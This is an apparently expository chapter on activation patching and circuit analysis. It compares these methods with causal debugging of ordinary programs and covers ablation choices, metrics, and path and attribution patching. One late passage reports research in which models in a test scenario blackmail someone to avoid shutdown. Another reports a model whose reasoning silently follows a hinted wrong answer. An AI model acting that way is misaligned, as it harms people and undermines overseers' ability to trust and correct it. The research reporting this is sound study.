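An unresolved test is at least easy to recognise. A worse case is a patched run that finishes normally after doing something neither original run did. Sumner and Zhang, in *Comparative Causality*, show this with a very small program:

```
if y > 1 and z < 6:
    y = 5
else:
    y = y + 1
print(y)
```

| Run | y | z | Branch taken | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
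| First run | 1 | 3 | else | 2 |
| Second run | 2 | 6 | else | 3 |
| First run with y from the second | 2 | 3 | if | 5 |
| First run with y and z from the second | 2 | 6 | else | 3 |

The outputs differ because y differs. But copying y alone makes the program execute a line that neither original run executed, and the output is 5. A search for whatever changes the output from 2 to 3 will therefore identify y and z together as the cause. Sumner and Zhang call this confounding.

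Confounding can occur even when the program takes no new branch. In another of their examples, a program has the list 0, 1, 2, 3, writes a 5 at position z and prints the entry at position y, counting positions from 0. In the first run, z is 2 and y is 1, so the program prints 1. In the second, z is 3 and y is 2, so it prints 2. Copying y from the second run into the first makes the program read position 2, where it has just written the 5, so it prints 5.

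Sumner and Zhang then used an improved version of Zeller's search to examine 15 real bugs in find, gnuplot, grep, make and tar. Confounding affected 11 of them. In one, tar failed to create a directory because the directory already existed. The failing run recorded this in two variables, one for the failure and one for the reason. Copying only the first made tar treat the failure as unrecoverable and stop, which it had not done in either original run.

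They fix this by controlling which branches a patched run can take. If both original runs went the same way at a condition, the patched run must also go that way. If they went different ways, the program evaluates the condition using the edited values. If only one run reached the condition, the patched run follows that one. In the small program, both runs took the else branch, so copying y alone now gives 3, and the search correctly identifies y.

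The newer search also tests copies in both directions and is limited to variables that a comparison of the two runs connects to the failure. With all these changes, it averaged 125 reruns and about 2.6 minutes per bug, compared with 1,109 reruns and 13.8 minutes for the older method. It found the root cause of 11 bugs, while the older method found 4. For the four bugs it missed, the passing run was too different from the failing one to explain the bug.

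However, the controlled run doesn't show that the unmodified program prints 5 when y is 2 and z is 3. It is more useful for explaining why these two runs differed, but less useful for finding out what the program would do with those values.

### The same edits in a neural network

The forward pass of a network avoids several of these problems and adds some of its own.

| | Ordinary program | Neural network |
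|---|---|---|
| Aligning two runs | Same instruction, reached through the same function calls | Same layer and token position |
| Pointers | Addresses differ between runs | No memory addresses among the activations |
| Control flow | An edit can switch branches | Fixed in most designs, but not with expert routing |
| External state | Files, connections, the clock | None during a forward pass |
| Cost of an edit | 20 to 27 seconds per test in the middle of the GCC run | One forward pass or less |
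| Meaning of the variables | Names and types chosen by programmers | No names |

For this kind of editing, the biggest advantage networks have over ordinary programs is that their activations have fixed shapes. Zeller could compare runs only where both had the same local variables, and HOWCOME had to match pieces of memory between the runs. Residual stream vectors don't need that step, but they are matched only by position. If a city's name is one token in one prompt and two in the other, every later word in the second prompt is one position further along, and a patch at the seventh token may copy the activation of the wrong word.

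Activations can still behave like pointers. An attention head compares vectors to decide where to read, so a vector may select "the fifth token". If the other prompt has a different word in that position, the copied vector will make the head read that word instead. This resembles the program that read from the list just after writing to it, and shows that confounding can occur in a network without branches.

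Some networks do have something like branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. An edit in an earlier layer can change the router's choice, so the token may pass through an expert that processed it in neither original run. An expert that was active in one run may have been inactive in the other, leaving no activation to copy. Researchers can force the router to repeat its original choices, but then, as with Sumner and Zhang's controlled branches, they can't see what the unmodified model would do.

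A single forward pass doesn't rely on a log of recorded results, because its whole input is available from the start. An edit can therefore change every later activation without the network needing a result that was never recorded. This advantage weakens when the model generates text, because a patch that changes one token also changes the context for every later token. Researchers can avoid this by giving the original and edited runs the same fixed text and comparing the logits at each position. This shows how the edit changes the model's next-token predictions, but not what the model would have written.

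Editing activations with a hook also adds very little time to a forward pass, and if the researcher has saved the activations before the edited layer, only the later layers need to run again. The researcher can often try every layer and position separately. In the middle of the GCC run, by contrast, each test took Zeller's tool 20 to 27 seconds, although GCC itself took only one second. Zeller therefore needed a search that tested as few combinations as possible.

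This method is harder to apply to networks because two runs can differ in so many values. Zeller expected trouble with numerical programs, and a forward pass is one. If two ten-token prompts differ only in the fifth token, the first four positions are identical in every layer, because attention reads only from the current and earlier positions. In a model with 4,096 numbers at each position, nearly all the numbers at the other six positions can differ, which makes up to 24,576 differences after a single layer, compared with 871 in GCC. A small part of the state may still decide the answer, as a single image patch did in Huang and Chang's counting network, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to test it for each behaviour.

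When a search succeeds, its result is harder to interpret in a network than in a program. HOWCOME reported that a particular pointer now pointed to itself, and a compiler developer could see from the names and types that this was wrong. A patching experiment might show that the answer depends on the vector at layer 14, position 9. The vector has no name, and its individual entries may not be the right units to edit, since the information could lie in a direction that combines hundreds of them. Parts of a program's state can also be hard to name. HOWCOME could once identify the addition node only through a long chain of links in a list, and Zeller called finding better names an open research problem.

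Networks also lack the error messages that delta debugging relied on. When Zeller copied 436 variables at once, GCC stopped and reported an inconsistent state, so the search could discard the test. A network normally returns a full set of logits whatever vector it receives. Suppose a patch is meant to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome" but instead makes "the" the most likely token. The logit for "Paris" may still fall, and a researcher who measures only that logit will mistake the broken run for a successful one.

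## Choosing the inputs, the inserted value and the measure

Much of the research on activation patching uses one small task, indirect object identification. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and predicts the next word. John is giving the bag, so the answer is Mary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, is good at this. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) counted 884 mistakes in 100,000 such prompts when the model had to choose between the two names.

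### One experiment from start to finish

The experiment needs a second prompt that changes the answer and little else. Replacing the second "John" gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", and the answer is now John. Each name is a single token, so every word keeps its position. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs, shown here with invented numbers:

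1. In the clean run, the model reads the first prompt and the researcher saves its activations. The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is 3.0.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the second prompt. The logit difference is −1.0, so the model prefers "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the second prompt again, but a hook replaces the output of one attention head with the output saved from the clean run. The later layers compute with the replacement, and the logit difference comes out at 2.0.

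The word "corrupted" is a little misleading, because the second prompt is ordinary English and "John" is the right answer to it. In debugging, one run would be the failure and the other a similar run that succeeded, as with Zeller's two runs of GCC.

The usual score is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

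In this example, the score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the preference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the preferences in the two original runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score is meaningless.

The researcher then repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads and averages the scores over many prompts. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads. Large models have too many components to test each one this way, so researchers often use approximations that need less computation. The scores needn't add up to 1, because a late component's activation already reflects the outputs of earlier ones, so patching it can restore their effects as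 well as its own.

### What the second prompt leaves the same

Patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it handles the language, but would miss where it looks up the fact if it does that the same way in both languages. In the John and Mary experiment, both prompts call for a name, so a component that only makes the model produce a name will score about 0, however much the answer depends on it.

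Even which name is changed can affect which heads patching detects. GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching detected only one of the three. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of patching detected all three. They recommend trying several changes.

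The choice of second prompt can also change what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the second prompt swaps one name for a random new one, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over the random one. Choosing between the two names is easier than producing the right one from scratch.

### What to insert

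Sometimes there is no good matched prompt, or the researcher wants to know what happens without a component. The component's output still needs some value, because later layers use it as input.

Suppose a head's output along some direction is 6 when the answer is Mary and 4 when it is John. The constant part, 5, carries no information about the answer, but later layers may have learned to depend on it. Setting the output to 0 removes both this constant and the information about the name, while setting it to the mean, 5, removes only the information about the name. Taking the output from a random other prompt gives 6 or 4, so half the time the head indicates the wrong name.

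| Inserted value | What it removes | What it leaves | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component adds | Nothing from the component | When later layers need the constant part |
| Mean over a set of inputs | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set | When no real activation is near the mean |
| Activation from a random other input | What is specific to this input | What all the inputs share | When the other input's content steers the answer |
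| Activation from a matched input | The difference between the two inputs | Everything the two inputs share | When the shared part is what matters |
| Optimised constant | What is specific to this input | Whatever disturbs the output least | When the constant hides part of the damage |
| Gaussian noise on the token vectors | Part of the content of the noised words | The other words and some traces of the noised ones | When later layers can't process the noise normally |

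Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that inserting zeros and inserting resampled values, taken from another input, can lead to opposite conclusions. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries each token's position to an attention head. The head needs the positions, but they are the same for every input, so inserting resampled values changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary. Inserting zeros destroys the positions and makes the connection look essential. Both results are correct, and which value to insert depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

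Zero ablation can also make a set of components look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept only selected attention heads and set the others to zero. Some selections did very well, although removing those heads from the full model did little harm. One explanation is that zeroing the other heads silenced some that interfere with the answer.

Mean ablation is milder, but removing all variation can still hurt a model that depends on some of it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this but still uses mean ablation, partly because it produces much more complete circuits than activation patching.

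Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may contradict what other components say. To keep spoofing small, they look for the constant that changes the model's output least on average:

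a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L( f(x; h ← a), f(x) )

As before, f(x; h ← a) is the output when the experimenter sets the component to a, and L measures how far this is from the normal output. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do less damage than the best constant. Random draws from other inputs can't do less damage on average either, because their average damage is the average of the damage done by each constant drawn, and an average is never lower than the lowest value in it.

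Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 17.7% as much as resampled activations and 33.0% as much as the mean. All four remove the component's information about the particular input, so the extra damage comes from spoofing. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage from zeroing a typical component. The best constants also gave the ranking of components closest to the one from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeros. However, finding the constants takes a small training run for each component and each task.

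Researchers can also add Gaussian noise to the input instead of writing a matched second prompt. They add random numbers to the vectors of the key words, run the model, and then restore clean activations one at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise can disturb the model in ways that a real prompt doesn't. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With the second name swapped, they gave similar attention to the name that was now correct. With noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other.

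The noise also made it harder to restore the answer. A group of earlier heads normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring these heads' clean activations recovered all of the logit difference after a name swap (1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

The choice between noise and real prompts affects a well-known result about where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Earlier work used noise and found a strong peak in the middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of real prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak with noise was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, the real prompts gave the sharper peak.

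### How far the score depends on the method

These choices matter even more when researchers ablate most of the network at once. They do this to test a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. The formula is the recovery formula again, with the fully ablated network in the place of the corrupted run:

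faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Some researchers divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the best-known circuit for the indirect-object task, reported 87% by this measure.

Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole component outputs with means. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Resampled activations gave lower scores than means. Scores were also lower when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean.

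The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. The circuit's scores are 100% and 1,000%, which average 550%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 / 1.55, or 129%. In the real data, some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit fails on many inputs.

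Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of how the task is defined. They suggest inserting zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean activations if it only needs to explain which name the model produces.

Later benchmarks confirm that the inserted value matters, but they haven't settled which one is best. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, circuits found by inserting values from matched prompts were usually the most faithful. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, one search method had an error of 0.03 with matched values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimised constants, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.75. However, the benchmark also used matched values to score the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way, as Mueller and colleagues note. They also tried the search on a model they had trained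 to contain a known circuit. There, matched values did worst, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimised constants, where 1 is perfect. That is only one model, but the result suggests that much of the advantage of matched values comes from the scoring.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest on the same benchmark. Its results include a second score, which rewards circuits for helping the model perform well. On the indirect-object task, matched values scored higher than means by this measure in GPT-2 (1.20 to 0.29) but lower in Qwen-2.5 (0.26 to 0.71).

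Zhang and colleagues came closer to debugging by testing whether a version of Wang and colleagues' circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model, GPT-2 small.

| Inserted value | Faithfulness | Model's correct answers reproduced | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled activation | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimised constant | 0.91 | about 100% | 10.0% |

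The circuit explains how the model gets the task right, but it can't explain most of the model's errors because it gives the correct answer on those prompts. The method with the lowest faithfulness reproduced the most errors. Some of those matches may be luck, since resampling also made the circuit wrong on about 9% of the prompts that the model gets right, and a disturbance that changes answers will sometimes produce the model's own wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues restored some of the heads missing from the circuit, with means as the inserted value, it reproduced 75% of the errors in a fresh test and lost almost none of the correct answers. So the cause of most of these failures lay in parts of the network that the circuit had left out.

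Some results hold up whatever values the researcher inserts. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the inserted values were zeros, means or activations chosen for each input. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set whole circuits to zero in five models and compared the lost accuracy with the loss from removing equally many random components. They reached the same conclusions with means. But *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports small circuits, found with values from corrupted prompts, whose accuracy fell to 0.00 when the researchers inserted means. It suggests that this sensitivity grows with the share of the network that the test ablates. If so, a result about one head with a large effect is fairly unlikely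 to depend on the inserted values, while a result about a tiny circuit may hold only for the values that produced it.

### Patching in both directions

The experiment with John and Mary inserted a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. The opposite, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run, is noising. The two often give different results.

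Suppose two components, A and B, both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component combines them with either OR or AND. With OR, the later component outputs 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, and with AND, it outputs 1 only if both are.

| Run | A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
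| Clean, with A from the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With OR, inserting the clean A into the corrupted run restores the output, so A looks important. Inserting the corrupted A into the clean run changes nothing because B is still 1, so A looks irrelevant. With AND, inserting the clean A into the corrupted run doesn't restore the output because B is still 0, but inserting the corrupted A into the clean run does change the output.

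Denoising therefore tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary. If a component passes only the first test, the model probably has another route to the same answer. If it passes only the second, it probably works together with something else. A component can fail both tests and still matter. Suppose the output is (A AND B) OR (C AND D), with all four at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Patching A alone has no effect in either direction, but patching A and B together into the corrupted run restores the output.

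Both patterns seem to occur in real models. Some attention heads act as backups when another head fails, which is like OR. Zhang and Nanda found possible evidence of AND in their work on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers together had a peak effect 1.75 times as large as the sum of their separate effects. One explanation they offer is that the layers perform part of the computation jointly.

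Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If both words in the corrupted prompt are random, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising alone would therefore reveal the neuron but not how the information reached it. Noising would reveal the head, the neuron and both words.

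It therefore makes sense to run both, as Sumner and Zhang's search did for ordinary programs. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), a careful recent example, patched three small models in both directions to find what makes them ask for help when asking lowers their score. The researchers chose the layers using 128 questions and tested them on 512 others. As controls, they inserted each activation back into its own run and compared every patch with a random change of the same size.

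### Logit difference, probability and accuracy

The same patch can get quite different scores from different measures. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next words. The logit differences from the first experiment then correspond to these probabilities:

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
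| Accuracy ("Mary" ranks first) | 0 or 1: here 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Accuracy measures only whether the answer crosses a threshold. A patch that raises the logit difference from −1.0 to −0.1 counts as a failure, while one that raises it to 0.1 counts as a full success, although the two are almost equally strong. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when many components each contribute a little. It is better for a final check, since people usually care whether the model gives the right answer.

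Probability changes smoothly, but the same change in a logit can affect it by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference suits the network's structure better, because the residual stream is a sum and each component adds roughly the same amount to the logit difference regardless of what the others add. It also cancels out anything that raises the logits of both names equally.

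The choice between probability and logit difference as the measure affects where researchers think the computation happens. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts, the total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.3 times that at its middle tokens using probability, but 1.2 times using logit difference.

Probability can also miss components that make the answer worse. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely. After the name swap, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too small to count as a detection. The logit difference has no such lower limit and detected both heads.

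Logit differences can mislead too. If a patch damages the model so badly that it gives both names equal logits, the difference goes from −1.0 to 0 and the recovery formula gives 0.25, even though nothing has been recovered and the model has only become worse at predicting "John". Checking the two logits separately, and which word ranks first, will usually reveal this. Another option is KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all possible next words are from those in the clean run. It detects damage anywhere in the output, but it also detects changes unrelated to the question.

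None of these measures helps if it is averaged over the wrong prompts. GPT-2 small fails on fewer than 1% of the indirect-object prompts, so its failures barely affect an average over all of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the prompts that the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong.

### Measuring the effect on long text

The indirect-object task needs one word. If the answer is longer, the researcher can keep the text fixed or let the patched model write.

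*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) keeps the text fixed. It studies how models read values off bar charts, where an answer can be several tokens long. Comparing only the first token would fail for, say, 125 and 128 if the model writes one digit at a time. Instead, the researchers feed each complete answer to the model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

S(answer) = Σ_t log P(token t, given the input and the answer's earlier tokens)

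One way to measure an edit's effect is to subtract one answer's score from the other's and put the difference into the recovery formula. This takes little compute and is exactly repeatable apart from rounding. It works well when there are two clear answers to compare.

Measuring how a patch changes what a model writes requires letting the patched model generate text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched models while they composed rhyming couplets, using activations from a run with a different rhyme, and checked whether the next line used the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the token position where patching worked moved from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30, while in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it stayed at the last word. For answers without such a clear target, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) let the patched model write up to 4,096 tokens and used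 an automatic checker to see whether the answer now followed an instruction the model had previously broken.

If the model samples its words, one text is not enough to measure a patch's effect. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches a single step of a run that is going wrong, using a run on the same prompt that went right, and vice versa. It also samples the prompt again without a patch, because a wrong run may turn into a right one by chance. If a model gives the right answer half the time, 100 samples with the patch and 100 without can easily differ by 10 percentage points even when the patch does nothing, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

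*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of fixed and sampled text. It examines which sentences determine the final answer in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The experiments used 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. They edited text rather than activations, but the measurement problem is the same.

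One method was to stop the model after each sentence and make it answer at once, 100 times. Calculations changed these answers most. The other method was to let the model continue normally from the same point, again 100 times, and compare the chains that kept a sentence with those where the model wrote something different in its place. In this test, planning sentences and expressions of doubt had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a model that has chosen a plan will usually do the necessary calculation sooner or later. The plan therefore has more effect on the answer when the model continues normally, even though a forced early answer changes most after the calculation.

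Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed and blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, to see which later sentences became less predictable. The results agreed with those from sampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures only the direct effect of one sentence on another, while sampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

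With sampling, the model may write the deleted idea again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the text. They tested four models in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that made a plan had more effect.

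They also tried inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more, in some cases stopping the blackmail entirely. This resembles the difference between inserting zeros and inserting real activations, since text that doesn't fit its surroundings may only show how the model handles odd text. The gap was smaller in the words immediately after the insertion, where handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 65% of cases and the model's own sentences changed it in 67%.

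In their closest equivalent to patching, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned the professor. They copied the first few sentences of this reasoning into a run without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. This rise was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for it.

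## Finding which component carries the failure

Activation patching tests one edit at a time, so finding the component behind a failure normally takes one rerun per candidate. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons (the numbers an MLP layer computes before it adds its result to the residual stream). Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens and the computer runs 20 forward passes a second.

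| What one edit replaces | Number of edits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A whole layer's output | 32 | 2 seconds |
| One head at all positions | 1,024 | 51 seconds |
| The residual stream after one layer, at one position | 3,200 | 3 minutes |
| One head at one position | 102,400 | 85 minutes |
| One MLP neuron at one position | 45,875,200 | 27 days |

These times are for one pair of prompts. With 100 pairs, the last row would take about seven years. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

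### From coarse edits to fine ones

Editing large parts of the network first, then subdividing only those that matter, saves a lot of time. In Llama, a researcher could patch the 32 layers, then the 128 heads in the four layers with the largest effects, then the ten most important heads at each of the 100 token positions. This takes 1,160 runs, compared with 102,400 for patching every head at every position.

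In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda runs a coarse search on the sentence with John and Mary in GPT-2 small, patching the residual stream at each of 12 layers and 14 tokens, for 168 runs in total. In the early layers, the patch restores the answer only at the name after the comma, the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the heads responsible must be among the 24 in those two layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the effect to four of them in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which mapped the circuit for this task.

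A coarse edit can also hide a component's effect. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains one head that makes the correct name more likely and another that makes it less likely. Patching the whole layer shows only the net effect, and if the two heads were equally strong, the layer would look irrelevant. Patching smaller groups of components reduces this risk but takes more runs.

### Why halving misses backups

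Delta debugging, which searches by repeated halving, worked well on GCC, but the same search works badly on a network whose components back each other up. Suppose there are eight candidate heads, and heads 3 and 6 both supply the correct name, although the model needs only one of them. Ablating heads 1 to 4 changes nothing because head 6 still works, and ablating heads 5 to 8 changes nothing because head 3 does. A researcher who discards every half that has no effect will discard all eight heads.

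Delta debugging is a more careful search because it keeps earlier edits in place. With heads 1 to 4 still ablated, it ablates heads 5 and 6 as well, and the answer disappears. Ablating heads 1 to 5 without head 6 leaves the answer intact, so the search reports head 6. But ablating head 6 alone has no effect on the model, and the search never identifies head 3. The search also misses a head when it inserts clean activations into the corrupted run. Restoring heads 1 to 4 brings the answer back, so the search narrows this to head 3 and never tests head 6.

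GPT-2 small has backups like these. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of its name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

The obvious remedy is to test combinations, but Llama's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit would still behave like the full model after they removed the same heads from both. Checking every subset of the 26 would have taken 67 million tests, so they checked only some. Removing random subsets or whole groups of similar heads revealed little difference between the circuit and the model. A greedy search, which built up a subset one head at a time, found cases where the two differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something that the easier tests had not detected.

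Kramár and colleagues describe a way to test combinations that takes less compute. Each run patches a random selection of components. A component's score is the average effect of the runs that included it minus the average effect of the runs that did not, so every run provides evidence about every component. In the example with eight heads, if each run ablates each head with a probability of one half, and losing the answer counts as an effect of 1, head 6 scores 0.5, because half of the runs that ablate it also ablate head 3. Kramár and colleagues treat such interactions as a source of bias, since they want to know what each component does on its own, but the interactions are useful to someone looking for backups. However, a real model would hardly work with half its heads ablated, and a run that ablates only a few will rarely ablate both heads in a pair.

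### Editing one connection

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. This can show that the head matters, but not which later component uses its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the patched output to only one of those components.

A researcher can patch only the connection from head A to head B because the residual stream is a sum. The researcher takes the stream that B would normally read, subtracts A's output, adds A's output from the other prompt, and gives the result to B alone. Every other component still reads A's original output. The layers after B then compute as usual, using B's new output.

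Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes through a network. They explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum:

A = x + f₀(x)

output = A + f₁(A)

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples its input. An input of 1 gives A = 3 and an output of 12, while an input of 0 gives 0 everywhere. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the value of f₀ comes from the run with input 0.

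| Who receives the patched f₀ | A as f₁ reads it | A in the final sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Only f₁ | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the final sum | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Ordinary patching lowers the output by 8. Path patching shows that 6 of that drop passes through f₁ and 2 goes straight to the output. The two parts add up to exactly 8 only because both layers in this example are linear.

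The number of connections grows with the square of the number of components, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues avoided testing them all by working backwards from the answer. They first patched the connection from each head to the logits, including every route that passed through no other attention head. This identified the name movers and two heads that work against them. They then patched the connections from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to, and found the four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching the connections into those four led back to heads that detect a repeated name. Each step took at most 144 edits per prompt.

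Path patching can also test a complete explanation by changing the input to every route that should not matter if the explanation is correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in a two-layer model for induction heads, which continue repeated text. The simplest account of how these heads work explained 28.2% of their effect on the model's predictions. Adding some routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The attention patterns had suggested the right heads, but the routes between them were more complicated than in the simplest account.

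### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Let M(a) be the measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a. Patching changes a by δ, the difference between its values in the two runs. The exact effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a)

If M were a straight line, the slope at a would be enough to calculate this without another run. Attribution patching assumes that it is:

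estimated effect = δ · ∇M(a)

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, a list of how fast M changes as each number in a changes. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If a head outputs (1.0, 2.0) in the corrupted run and (1.5, 1.0) in the clean run, δ is (0.5, −1.0). With a gradient of (2.0, −0.4), the estimated effect is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4.

The method is fast because one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every activation at once. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass together take about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda, who introduced the method, calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at 100 positions would take 120,000 forward passes, so the estimate is about 30,000 times faster.

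Researchers usually shortlist the components with the largest estimated effects and then patch them. This catches overestimated effects but misses important components whose estimates are near zero, because those are never patched.

### When the slope misleads

Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's share of attention is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score minus the other token's score. The share is almost flat near 0 when s is very negative, rises steeply around s = 0 and flattens out near 1. In the corrupted run, s is −4 and the share is 0.018. In the clean run, s is 4 and the share is 0.982. Patching the clean value of s into the corrupted run raises the share by 0.964. But the slope at −4 is only 0.0177, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 8 × 0.0177, about 0.14.

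Kramár and colleagues found that this was a common reason for missing important components. They fixed it by calculating the new attention shares exactly and estimating only what happens afterwards, which takes less computing than two extra forward passes. They also found that opposite effects can cancel. If a component raises the measure by 10 along one route and lowers it by 9 along another, its true effect is 1, but if the method overestimates the second route by 10%, its estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. To address this, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

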